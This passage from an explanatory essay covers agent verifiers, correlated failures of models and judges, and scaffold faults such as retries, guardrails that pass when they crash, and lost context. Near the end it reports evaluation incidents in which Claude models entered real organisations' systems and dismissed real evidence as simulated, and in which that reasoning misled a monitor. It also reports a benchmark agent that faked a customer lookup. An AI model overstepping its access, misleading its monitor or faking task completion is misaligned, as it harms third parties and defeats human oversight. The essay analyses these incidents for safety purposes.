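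*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a request in ordinary language, such as "refunds may go only to the card that paid". One call to a language model turns the request into a short Python function that allows or blocks an action, and another generates formal conditions for that function. If anything is ambiguous, the system either asks the user or picks the most plausible reading itself. It then generates tests and repairs the function until the function passes or the system reaches a limit on attempts. Finally, a program verifier, Nagini, tries to prove that whenever the inputs satisfy the pre-conditions, the function finishes and its result satisfies the post-conditions. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model for another attempt. All this happens before the agent starts work, so checking an action later only requires running the function.

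VeriGuard proves that the policy code meets its conditions. It assumes that those conditions match what the user wanted, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to confirm this because a language model wrote the conditions. It also assumes that the code receives the right inputs, which another language model extracts from the agent's text while the agent is running. An example in VeriGuard's prompt shows how this could go wrong. The extractor is given a sentence about emailing alex@example.com and a second person identified only by name, and it is supposed to return two addresses. It would have to guess the second address, and a proved policy about recipients would then be applied to that guess.

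The experiments suggest that most of the measured protection came from parts of the system other than the formal proof. On Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents, VeriGuard cut the average success rate of attacks to zero. So did a plain model judge that received the same information, but agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63% of their legitimate tasks with VeriGuard and only 40% with the judge. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the formal proof. On a second benchmark, Mind2Web-SC, where certain users may not perform certain web actions, VeriGuard with GPT-4o blocked 99% of the forbidden actions, but about 9% of the actions it blocked were permitted. The proof does not rule out such errors, since they can come from the conditions or the extracted inputs.

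Enforcement matters as well. When VeriGuard only warned the agent about a violation and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded.

VeriGuard's proof also covers only the decision to allow an action, not what the tool then does. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) addresses the tool's effects. The parties to a contract write clauses that must hold at all times, along with a model of each tool that lists every state the tool might lead to. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the clauses will still hold after the call. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and makes the call only if the proof is valid.

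In their notation, C(s) means that the state s satisfies the clauses, View(s) is the part of s that the agent can see, and D(i, s, s′) means that calling the tool with input i in state s might lead to s′. If the agent sees v, it must prove that for every state s with View(s) = v and C(s),

some s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every s′ with D(i, s, s′) satisfies C(s′).

The first half ensures that the model covers the call. Without it, a call outside the model would pass automatically, because there would be no outcomes to check. The full version also allows for changes while the Airlock is checking the proof.

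Suppose the clause says that total refunds on an item must never exceed its price. If the agent can see every refund so far and there have been none, the proof for an $80 payment is simple arithmetic. But suppose refunds can also be made at the returns desk, and the agent cannot see these until the next day. In one state consistent with the agent's view, the desk has already refunded $80, and another payment would bring the total to $160, which is more than the item's price. The statement to be proved is therefore false, so no proof exists and the payment is blocked until the shop gives the agent an up-to-date view. None of the checks discussed so far would have stopped this payment. However, if whoever described the system forgot about the desk, the proof would succeed and the shop would pay twice.

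Ciliberto and colleagues are unusually explicit about such assumptions. Their first theorem is that the clauses hold at every instant, whatever the agent requests. It assumes a sound checker, tool models that include everything the tools can do, an Airlock that runs as written, and a control routine that starts the contract properly and keeps it within the clauses between calls. The theorem is about the system's description of the world. It extends to the world itself only if that description stays accurate and the clauses imply the protection people want. The guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's skill or intentions, so it holds for any agent, even a malicious one, provided the agent can act only through the Airlock.

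The guarantee covers only what the agent must not do, so an agent that never finds a proof breaks no clause and pays no refunds. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, but they leave open how often agents could find proofs in time and how accurately written contracts would capture what people meant. In one of their examples, a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so an agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip.

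### Where no such check exists

Some requirements are hard to state formally because people settle them by judgement. In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a family wants a suitable hotel. No formula defines suitability, so the parties agree in advance on a particular model and prompt to rate each hotel, and the contract requires a score of at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock records the rating, so the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better one. A valid proof then establishes only that the recorded score is at least 7, and a hotel could still write its description to win a high score. The proof, the strongest verifier in the table, therefore relies on a model's judgement, the weakest. A proof that covered the refund agent's second check, which decides whether "one side dead" counts as a fault, would rely on the same kind of judgement.

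Other requirements are precise but concern facts that the system cannot observe. The headphones either work or they don't, but the shop has only the customer's word for it, and better logic can't supply the missing observation. Much professional advice has a similar problem, because it may take years to find out whether a treatment or an investment was a good choice, if anyone finds out at all.

For other tasks, a strong check is possible in principle but takes too much work. Xena mentions that formally stating the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, takes over 10,000 lines of code on top of Lean's standard mathematical library, before any proof. Most business rules are much simpler, but someone still has to write them precisely, and no general procedure can settle every statement that a contract might require an agent to prove.

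For the refund agent, the shop can run strong checks on the amount, the recipient and earlier refunds, because it can keep accurate records of them and state exactly what they should be. The condition of the headphones is harder to check. The shop could ask for them back and have someone plug them in, but for an $80 item the postage and staff time might cost more than the occasional false claim.

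## When the model and its verifier fail together

Suppose a component fails on one demand in a thousand, and so does a second component added to catch its failures. Multiplying the two rates gives a system that fails once in a million demands. This is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one component's failure does not change the chance that the other fails on the same demand. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, warn engineers not to assume independence in software. Two programs usually fail together more often than the product suggests, because the same demands tend to be difficult for both. They may also suffer a common-cause failure, in which a shared weakness, such as a sensor or a misread requirement, defeats both at once.

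The false acceptance rate used so far accounts for joint failures only if the shop measures it on its own model's wrong proposals. If the shop tests the verifier on mistakes that staff invented or that another model made, it might measure 2% when the true rate is 20%. For example, Iyengar found that the original tests for the HumanEval programming tasks accepted about 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

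### Twenty-seven programs and their shared mistakes

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a way to get reliable software from programmers who make mistakes. Several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The argument for this method depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of that assumption.

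Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data, evaluated 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

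Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. Others forgot, when checking whether three points lay on a line, that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson concluded that a voting system may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, but not that voting is useless, and they limited the finding to this one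 problem.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five AI coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the screening. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs were supposed to find the smallest circle that contains three points but instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much bigger. Programs in all three languages and from several of the tools contained this mistake.

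Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. One bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and much of the gain came because the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, probably because at least two of their members had the circle mistake. Voting therefore hardly helped with mistakes that were common among the programs.

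### Why separate work does not give separate failures

Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on demand x. This is the difficulty of x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

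P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The probability that two programs written in complete isolation both fail on a demand is the product of their failure rates plus the variance of the difficulty across demands. This variance is zero only if every demand is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs will fail together more often than the product suggests.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that come from two different development processes, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

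P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both processes. If the demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than under independence.

In every row of the example table, each of two components fails on one request in a thousand.

| How each component fails (illustrative) | Both fail on the same request |
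|---|---|
| 0.1% of the time on every request | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% of the time on the same 1% of requests | 1 in 10,000 |
| Always, on the same 0.1% of requests | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% of the time, each on a different 1% of requests | Never |

In the second row, the components do not influence each other. On a hard request, each has a 10% chance of failing whether or not the other fails. Across all requests, the rate at which they fail together is still a hundred times the product of their individual failure rates, because the same requests are hard for both.

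The refund agent's two models belong in the third row. Both read the shop's policy, where 30 days was mistyped as 14, so they go wrong on exactly the same requests. The model and the amount check are closer to the last row, because a confusing message from the customer doesn't make it harder for the code to subtract one price from another.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies have a lot in common, including much of their training text. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B, a similar model from Google, on 128 MATH problems. The two models' solve rates for individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 of the problems, each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. Mixing attempts from the two raised the success rate by 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 5 points if their failures had been independent.

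When two models both get a case wrong, they do less damage if their answers differ, because the disagreement can send the case to a person. But they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing the refund agent's second model with a stronger one from another company might therefore reduce that model's errors while making the remaining ones more like the first model's.

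Models also make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem, since they offer only a few wrong answers and one is often tempting, while a model that writes out a refund amount can be wrong in many more ways.

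When a model acts as a judge, what matters is whether it accepts another model's mistake. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges in Iyengar's data accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such a panel is worth. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

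k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges. Adding any number of similar judges would not raise this above about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine all agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the whole panel. Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included many items on which people disagreed. But the same formula gave similar results in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where ten judges choosing the better of two responses were worth 3.51 independent ones.

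Extra judges can even make acceptance less precise. Iyengar describes each answer by the share of judges that would accept it. If 75% of judges would accept a particular wrong answer, it passes one randomly chosen judge 75% of the time, but it passes a majority vote of nine randomly chosen judges about 95% of the time. If only 25% would accept it, it passes the majority vote about 5% of the time. Voting amplifies whichever verdict most judges favour, for right answers as well as wrong ones. The precision ceiling falls whenever voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones.

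This is why nine calls helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500. On GPQA, only a minority of judges favored a typical wrong answer, so voting removed it. The ceiling rose on 86% of the questions, and its average went from 57% to 64%. On MATH-500, the ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, and its average stayed at about 72%. The shop could find out which case applies to it by running several judges on a few hundred old proposals that staff have already marked as right or wrong.

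### A simple channel that may be perfect

Engineers faced the problem of joint failure at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Two protection systems watch the reactor, and either can shut it down alone. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and is simple enough that someone might reasonably claim its design has no faults.

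Littlewood and Rushby found a way to use such a claim without being certain of it. Let p_A be the chance that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the chance that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, where "perfect" means that it will never fail critically, however long it is in use. Then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If A fails once in a thousand demands, and there is a one in a hundred chance that B is imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The calculation looks like the multiplication that opened this section, but p_B is the probability that B has any critical fault, not the rate at which B fails.

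The system can fail on a demand only if A fails on it and B is imperfect, since a perfect B would prevent the failure. We conservatively assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. If we know p_A and p_B, learning that A failed on a particular demand suggests that the demand is hard, but it doesn't change the probability that B is perfect, because B is either perfect for all demands or not perfect at all. The two events are therefore independent, and the probability of system failure is at most p_A × p_B.

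With two complex channels, the last step no longer holds. If A fails, the demand is probably hard, so B is more likely to fail on it too. Engineers then need the covariance, which is very difficult to estimate for a particular system.

The bound requires that B can keep the system safe by itself, that the channels share as little machinery as possible, and that "critical failure" covers everything that would actually be dangerous. A formal proof that B meets its specification supports the claim that B is perfect but does not establish it, because the specification may be wrong. Finding a critical fault refutes the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby hold that the whole channel then needs replacing. Such a fault can turn up even in a small, heavily studied program, as it did when Lean's kernel accepted an invalid proof in 2026.

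A mistaken requirement shared by a system and its monitor can make both fail, as happened on a flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever it rated healthier. The computer it selected worked out the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both the loss of fuel control and the ignored alarm to a single mistaken idea of what makes a computer healthy.

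### When nobody knows the two probabilities

The proof treats p_A and p_B as known. In practice, assessors have to estimate them, and doubts about one can spread to the other. If A keeps failing in tests, the assessors may begin to suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and B's developers worked from the same requirements. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that some common fault defeats both channels on every demand. The bound becomes roughly

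C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' own probabilities. With C at one in 100,000 and the values used above, the result is two in 100,000. Improving either channel now helps only up to a point, because C stays where it is. British nuclear guidance recommends the same figure, one in 100,000, as the limit for claims about common-cause faults.

Later work relaxes the idea of perfection. However many tests a channel passes, it may still have a tiny failure rate instead of none. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore call a channel "quasi-perfect" if its failure rate is at most some very small ε. If p_B is now the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

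ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

This small change makes testing more useful, because successful tests increase confidence that a channel is quasi-perfect. Under the cautious assumptions in the group's earlier work, even an endless run of successful tests might not increase confidence that the channel is perfect.

Zhao and colleagues also show how much linked doubts can weaken the guaranteed bound on a system's average failure rate. Suppose assessors are 95% sure that p_A is below one in 100,000 and 95% sure that p_B is below one in 100. If they can say nothing else, both claims might be wrong together, and the system might then fail on every demand, so the bound is about one in 20. If they are also certain that p_A is at most one in 1,000 and p_B at most one in ten, the bound drops to about five in a million, which shows that weaker claims held with certainty can give a better bound than stronger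 claims held with 95% confidence.

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, shows that assuming an imperfect B fails whenever A does makes the bound safe before any failures occur but can mislead people who later update their estimates. If A fails once and B does not, the assumption implies that B is perfect, which is far too optimistic. If B fails while A works, the system as a whole still works, but the failure shows that B is not perfect. People who record only failures of the whole system will miss this, so they need records for each channel.

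### The refund limit and the judging model

The refund agent's $200 limit fits this scheme well. The hazard here is a single payment above $200, which goes out only if the model proposes it and the code fails to reject it. The model, with its retries, is channel A, and the few lines of code that compare the amount with 200 are channel B.

The figures here are illustrative. Some customers have valid claims above $200, so the model may well propose such a payment on one request in 20. If a careful review of the code leaves one chance in a thousand that the code is imperfect, the product is one in 20,000. Adding one in 100,000 for common causes brings the total to six in 100,000. An example of a common cause is an order priced in pounds but recorded in dollars, which would let through a payment of 190 that costs the shop more than $200. If a customer found a way to make the model propose a huge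 refund every time, p_A would rise to 1, but the bound would still be only about one in a thousand.

The check runs only on amounts the model proposes, so a fault in the check could stay hidden for months if none of those amounts triggers the fault. The shop should therefore also test the check directly, with amounts just above and far above the limit. It should count the valid payments that the check blocks, too. Littlewood and Rushby treat unnecessary interventions as a separate kind of failure with its own consequences, which here are mostly lost staff time.

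The argument applies to one hazard at a time. For the hazard of paying more than the shop owes, the amount check is known to be imperfect because it misses refunds made at the returns desk that day. So p_B is 1, and the bound is no better than the model's own failure rate. The check still stops many overpayments, but the shop has to measure how many.

The judging model is in the same position for every hazard. Nobody could seriously claim that it will never accept a wrong reason, and a near-zero failure rate is no more believable, given that judges accept half of all wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark. So p_B is again 1, and the bound gives the judge no credit. Any credit has to come from measuring how often the two models fail together on the shop's own requests. A refund that both models get wrong looks just like one that both get right, so someone has to check a sample of the accepted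 refunds, including refunds of zero, against evidence that neither model used.

The shop can also remove some shared causes of error without measuring anything. If the judge reads the policy published on the shop's website instead of the typed copy, the two models can disagree about a customer who reports a fault on day 20. Buying the judge from a different company would not help, because both models would still read the 14-day limit in the typed copy.

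## How scaffolds themselves fail

The calculations so far assume that the scaffold works as intended, with retries replacing failed attempts, checks running whenever the code calls them, and the model receiving the information it needs. In practice, each of these can go wrong, and a better model may not help.

### Retrying an action that had already worked

Suppose the refund agent's $80 proposal passes both checks, and the workflow code sends the payment. The money goes out, but the network loses the confirmation. The code records a timeout and sends the payment again, so the customer receives $160. The amount check won't catch the second payment if the order record shows a refund only after the confirmation arrives.

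Retrying an action is riskier than retrying a proposal, which is harmless because the proposal can be thrown away. An action may have taken effect even if it returned an error message. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a remedy in a simulated office. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts after an action had gone through, delays before a change became visible, half-finished actions and conflicts with other people's changes.

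The baseline agent retried after an error without checking whether the intended result already existed. The improved version checked first and retried only if the result was missing. It also attached an idempotency key to each request, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and ignore it. At the highest fault level, the baseline duplicated an action in 72% of runs on the customer task and 76% on the invoice task. The improved version cut both figures to 20%. Each setting had only 25 runs, and two of the six reductions across all fault levels fell just short of statistical significance, but the two largest are unlikely to be due to chance.

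On the invoice task, the baseline still reached the right final state in 96% of runs at the highest fault level, but it duplicated its work three times out of four. A test that checked only the final state would have given it a good score.

Checking first does not prevent every duplicate, because an out-of-date record can make a completed action look as if it failed. In a separate comparison, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as one that checked and then retried. The shop could therefore look up any unclear payment with the payment company and send it to staff if its status is still unclear. If the shop uses idempotency keys, the workflow code should build them from the claim number, because a key built from the model's text would change whenever the model reworded its reason.

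### Agents that do not recover from a refusal

When a verifier blocks a bad action, the agent still has to finish the task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens next, using τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The agent must follow rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. The paper compares a model acting directly with two designs in which the same model also plans and verifies each action. In one of these designs, the verifier's prompt repeats the rules.

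The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke a rule, but the agents never completed more than about 5% of tasks in any setting without breaking one. After a block, between almost zero and 21% of episodes ended in success. Planning and verification together increased token use by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

The blocking does not account for all of these failures, because the models were small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and failed most tasks anyway. Episodes with a rejection and no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither and 7.7% for episodes with both a rejection and a tool error. The current leading models would probably recover much more often, but the experiment cannot show how much more.

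Many of the recorded successes were also worthless. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the benchmark counted the task as complete. Sah and colleagues propose that ordinary code should reject any identifier that did not come from an earlier lookup.

Their own scaffold accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row so that the episode could continue. This happened in only 28 episodes, one of which ended in success, so it barely affected the results. No shop should copy this rule, because in the refund agent it would pay out the very proposals that the verifier had rejected every time. The shop's agent sends such requests to staff instead.

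### Checks that pass everything when they crash

A check can also let work through because it never ran. Developers use OpenAI's Guardrails library to screen a model's inputs and outputs. If a check fails to execute, for instance because someone misspelled a model's name, the library by default reports that it found no violation, and the program continues. Developers have to switch on a strict mode to get an error instead. Mend's *Error handling*, the documentation for another guardrail library, describes the same default, although that library also records that the check failed. The documentation lists missing software and network errors among the possible causes.

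Both libraries call this default "fail-safe", which is an odd name for it. A railway signal that fails safe turns red.

Treating a verifier crash as a pass can greatly increase the refund agent's wrong payments. In an illustrative case, the better version of the verifier accepts 2% of wrong proposals. If it crashes on 1% of requests, about 3% of wrong proposals get through, and the share of payments that are wrong rises from 0.23% to about 0.35%. If a misspelled model name made the verifier crash every time, one payment in ten would be wrong. The clearest symptom would be that rejections had stopped, which a busy shop might mistake for a good sign.

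This default also weakens the claim that the $200 limit may be perfect. The comparison with 200 could be flawless, but if the model writes "2,000" with a comma, the comparison might raise an error on text that the payment company can read. Any claim of perfection has to cover both the check and the code that runs it and handles its errors.

Blocking everything when a check crashes also has a drawback, since an outage would send every refund to staff. Letting the message through may be better when the check is on the politeness of a reply, but letting a payment through rarely is.

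A scaffold can also fail because its steps run in the wrong order. OpenAI's documentation warns developers not to add a user's message to the conversation history until the checks have passed. Otherwise a blocked message stays in the history, and the model receives it on every later turn.

### Errors that travel between steps

In a longer workflow, each step works on the output of earlier ones, so a mistake can spread. Checking every step would catch more mistakes but can be very expensive. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Sherlock* that a single verifier could multiply the cost of a model's answer by up to 53, so they measured where in a workflow an error does the most damage.

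The researchers ran each workflow normally, then spoiled one step, reran everything after it and recorded how far the final accuracy fell. They spoiled steps by changing the step's instructions, deleting context from earlier steps, or replacing the step's output with a faulty one. They mixed these three kinds of fault in the proportions that earlier research had found in real multi-agent systems. The experiment covered more than 100 workflows and 15,000 recorded runs, on reasoning, mathematics and programming tasks.

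Ro and colleagues found that errors in the last step did the most harm, because no later step could correct them. Errors in the first step came second, since a misread request affects everything that follows. Later steps often repaired mistakes made in the middle, but less often when the faulty step combined many inputs. The number of later steps that used an output made little difference. With a limited budget, they would therefore verify the last step, then the first, and then the steps that combine the most inputs. Their full system, which also chose a suitable type of verifier for each step, raised accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with no verification.

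The refund agent already has checks just before its last step. Its first step, fetching the order, is less well protected, so a customer who swaps two digits in the order number could send $80 to a stranger.

*Sherlock* saves time by starting later steps while the verifier is still working, then discarding their results if the verifier finds a mistake. That is fine for a draft or a calculation, but it would be dangerous for the shop's payments, which are much harder to take back. Any step that moves money therefore has to wait for its verifier, wherever it comes in the workflow.

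### Lost context and the decline of Claude Code

Missing context accounted for almost a fifth of the failures in Ro and colleagues' mixture. It also contributed to a well-documented decline in Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In the spring of 2026, users complained that the agent had become much worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

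Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. Developers who called the same models directly were not affected.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Why testing did not prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort by default instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which looked like a good trade |
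| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | The tests that Anthropic ran before release showed no decline |

A bug in Claude Code caused the model to lose context. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the code deleted it again on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had started, and users saw it repeat itself and make strange choices.

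This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff, who used the product every day, though many of them used a different version from the public one. Finding the cause took over a week even after the complaints began. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, hard to tell apart from the usual variation in complaints.

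An instruction in the prompt to write less limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic found the damage this instruction caused only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

The change in reasoning effort was a different sort of mistake, because the tests did pick up a loss of quality and Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, but a gradual release might have. Anthropic has since promised gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality, broad tests on each model for every change to the prompt, and wider staff use of the public version.

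### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Some scaffolds divide a task among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The programmers could not message each other. The main task was to build a program that decides whether to treat or discharge intensive-care patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

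The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so no program could meet both goals on the test patients. The researchers wanted to see which goal would go unmet.

The teams usually fell short on safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but at most about 5 for the two weaker models. On another task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other four models. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave on another.

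Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it when they did notice. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be too high because the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every label. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

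People often want an agent to stay within its assigned job, since one that freely rewrites other agents' work can also do damage. The problem here was that no one was responsible for the safety of the whole program.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models a little. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety was also unreliable. The best single measure on the sepsis task was putting one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. Results improved further when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. The document did not lead to more testing, so it probably worked by making each agent's choices more cautious. With both measures,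 the teams returned to the single agent's range on the sepsis task. On the news task, they came close for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind.

All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently. But the shop could easily create the same gap by giving one agent the order records, another the policy and a third the payments. Each agent could do its job well without any of them checking whether the returns desk had already refunded the customer.

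### When the test environment and the model both go wrong

It is less clear what the scaffold did wrong in a group of incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 than in the cases above. Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to search a fictional company's network for a hidden piece of text. An outside partner had built the test environment. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and no prompt specified which systems were off limits.

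Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and revised its assessment. It still regarded a configuration error as the immediate cause, but now described the models' behaviour as a second failure.

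The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Researchers later showed fresh copies of the same model the outputs it had received, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. So it could read the evidence correctly, but did not do so while trying to finish a long task.

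Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. When researchers replayed the incident and added a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. If a scaffold states the model's limits only once, at the start of a task lasting many hours, the statement may therefore have little effect.

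The blame falls differently in the other incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. In replays, a firm note that access was prohibited stopped it completely. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to quit, but a misconfiguration in the test software prevented it from doing so. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also entered a third party's system. The scaffold had left open a connection that should have been closed.

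One way to decide which part failed is to ask what would have happened if only that part had been different. Anthropic believes that a properly isolated environment would have prevented the incidents, whatever the model did. Changing the model would have helped less. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are uncertain because the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the models that misbehaved said they thought the setting was fake, which was true in the simulations. I still don't think the comparison excuses the model, because a model that weighed the evidence properly would have stopped, even though the open connection made the harm possible.

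 The two failures were also linked, because the false statement in the prompt gave the model a ready reason to dismiss what it saw.

The model's reasoning could also mislead a verifier. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed it. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated were enough to make the monitor treat the activity as permitted.

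Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it. It also asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. If someone misconfigures the network, an instruction still applies, but a claim becomes false and misleads the model. The refund agent's prompt could mislead the model in the same way if it included the claim that the order record lists every refund.

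## Testing the model and testing the system

Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026 although the models inside it had not changed, so tests of the models alone would have found nothing wrong. Conversely, a product can do well in a test because its scaffold caught the model's mistakes, and the result is then weak evidence about the model.

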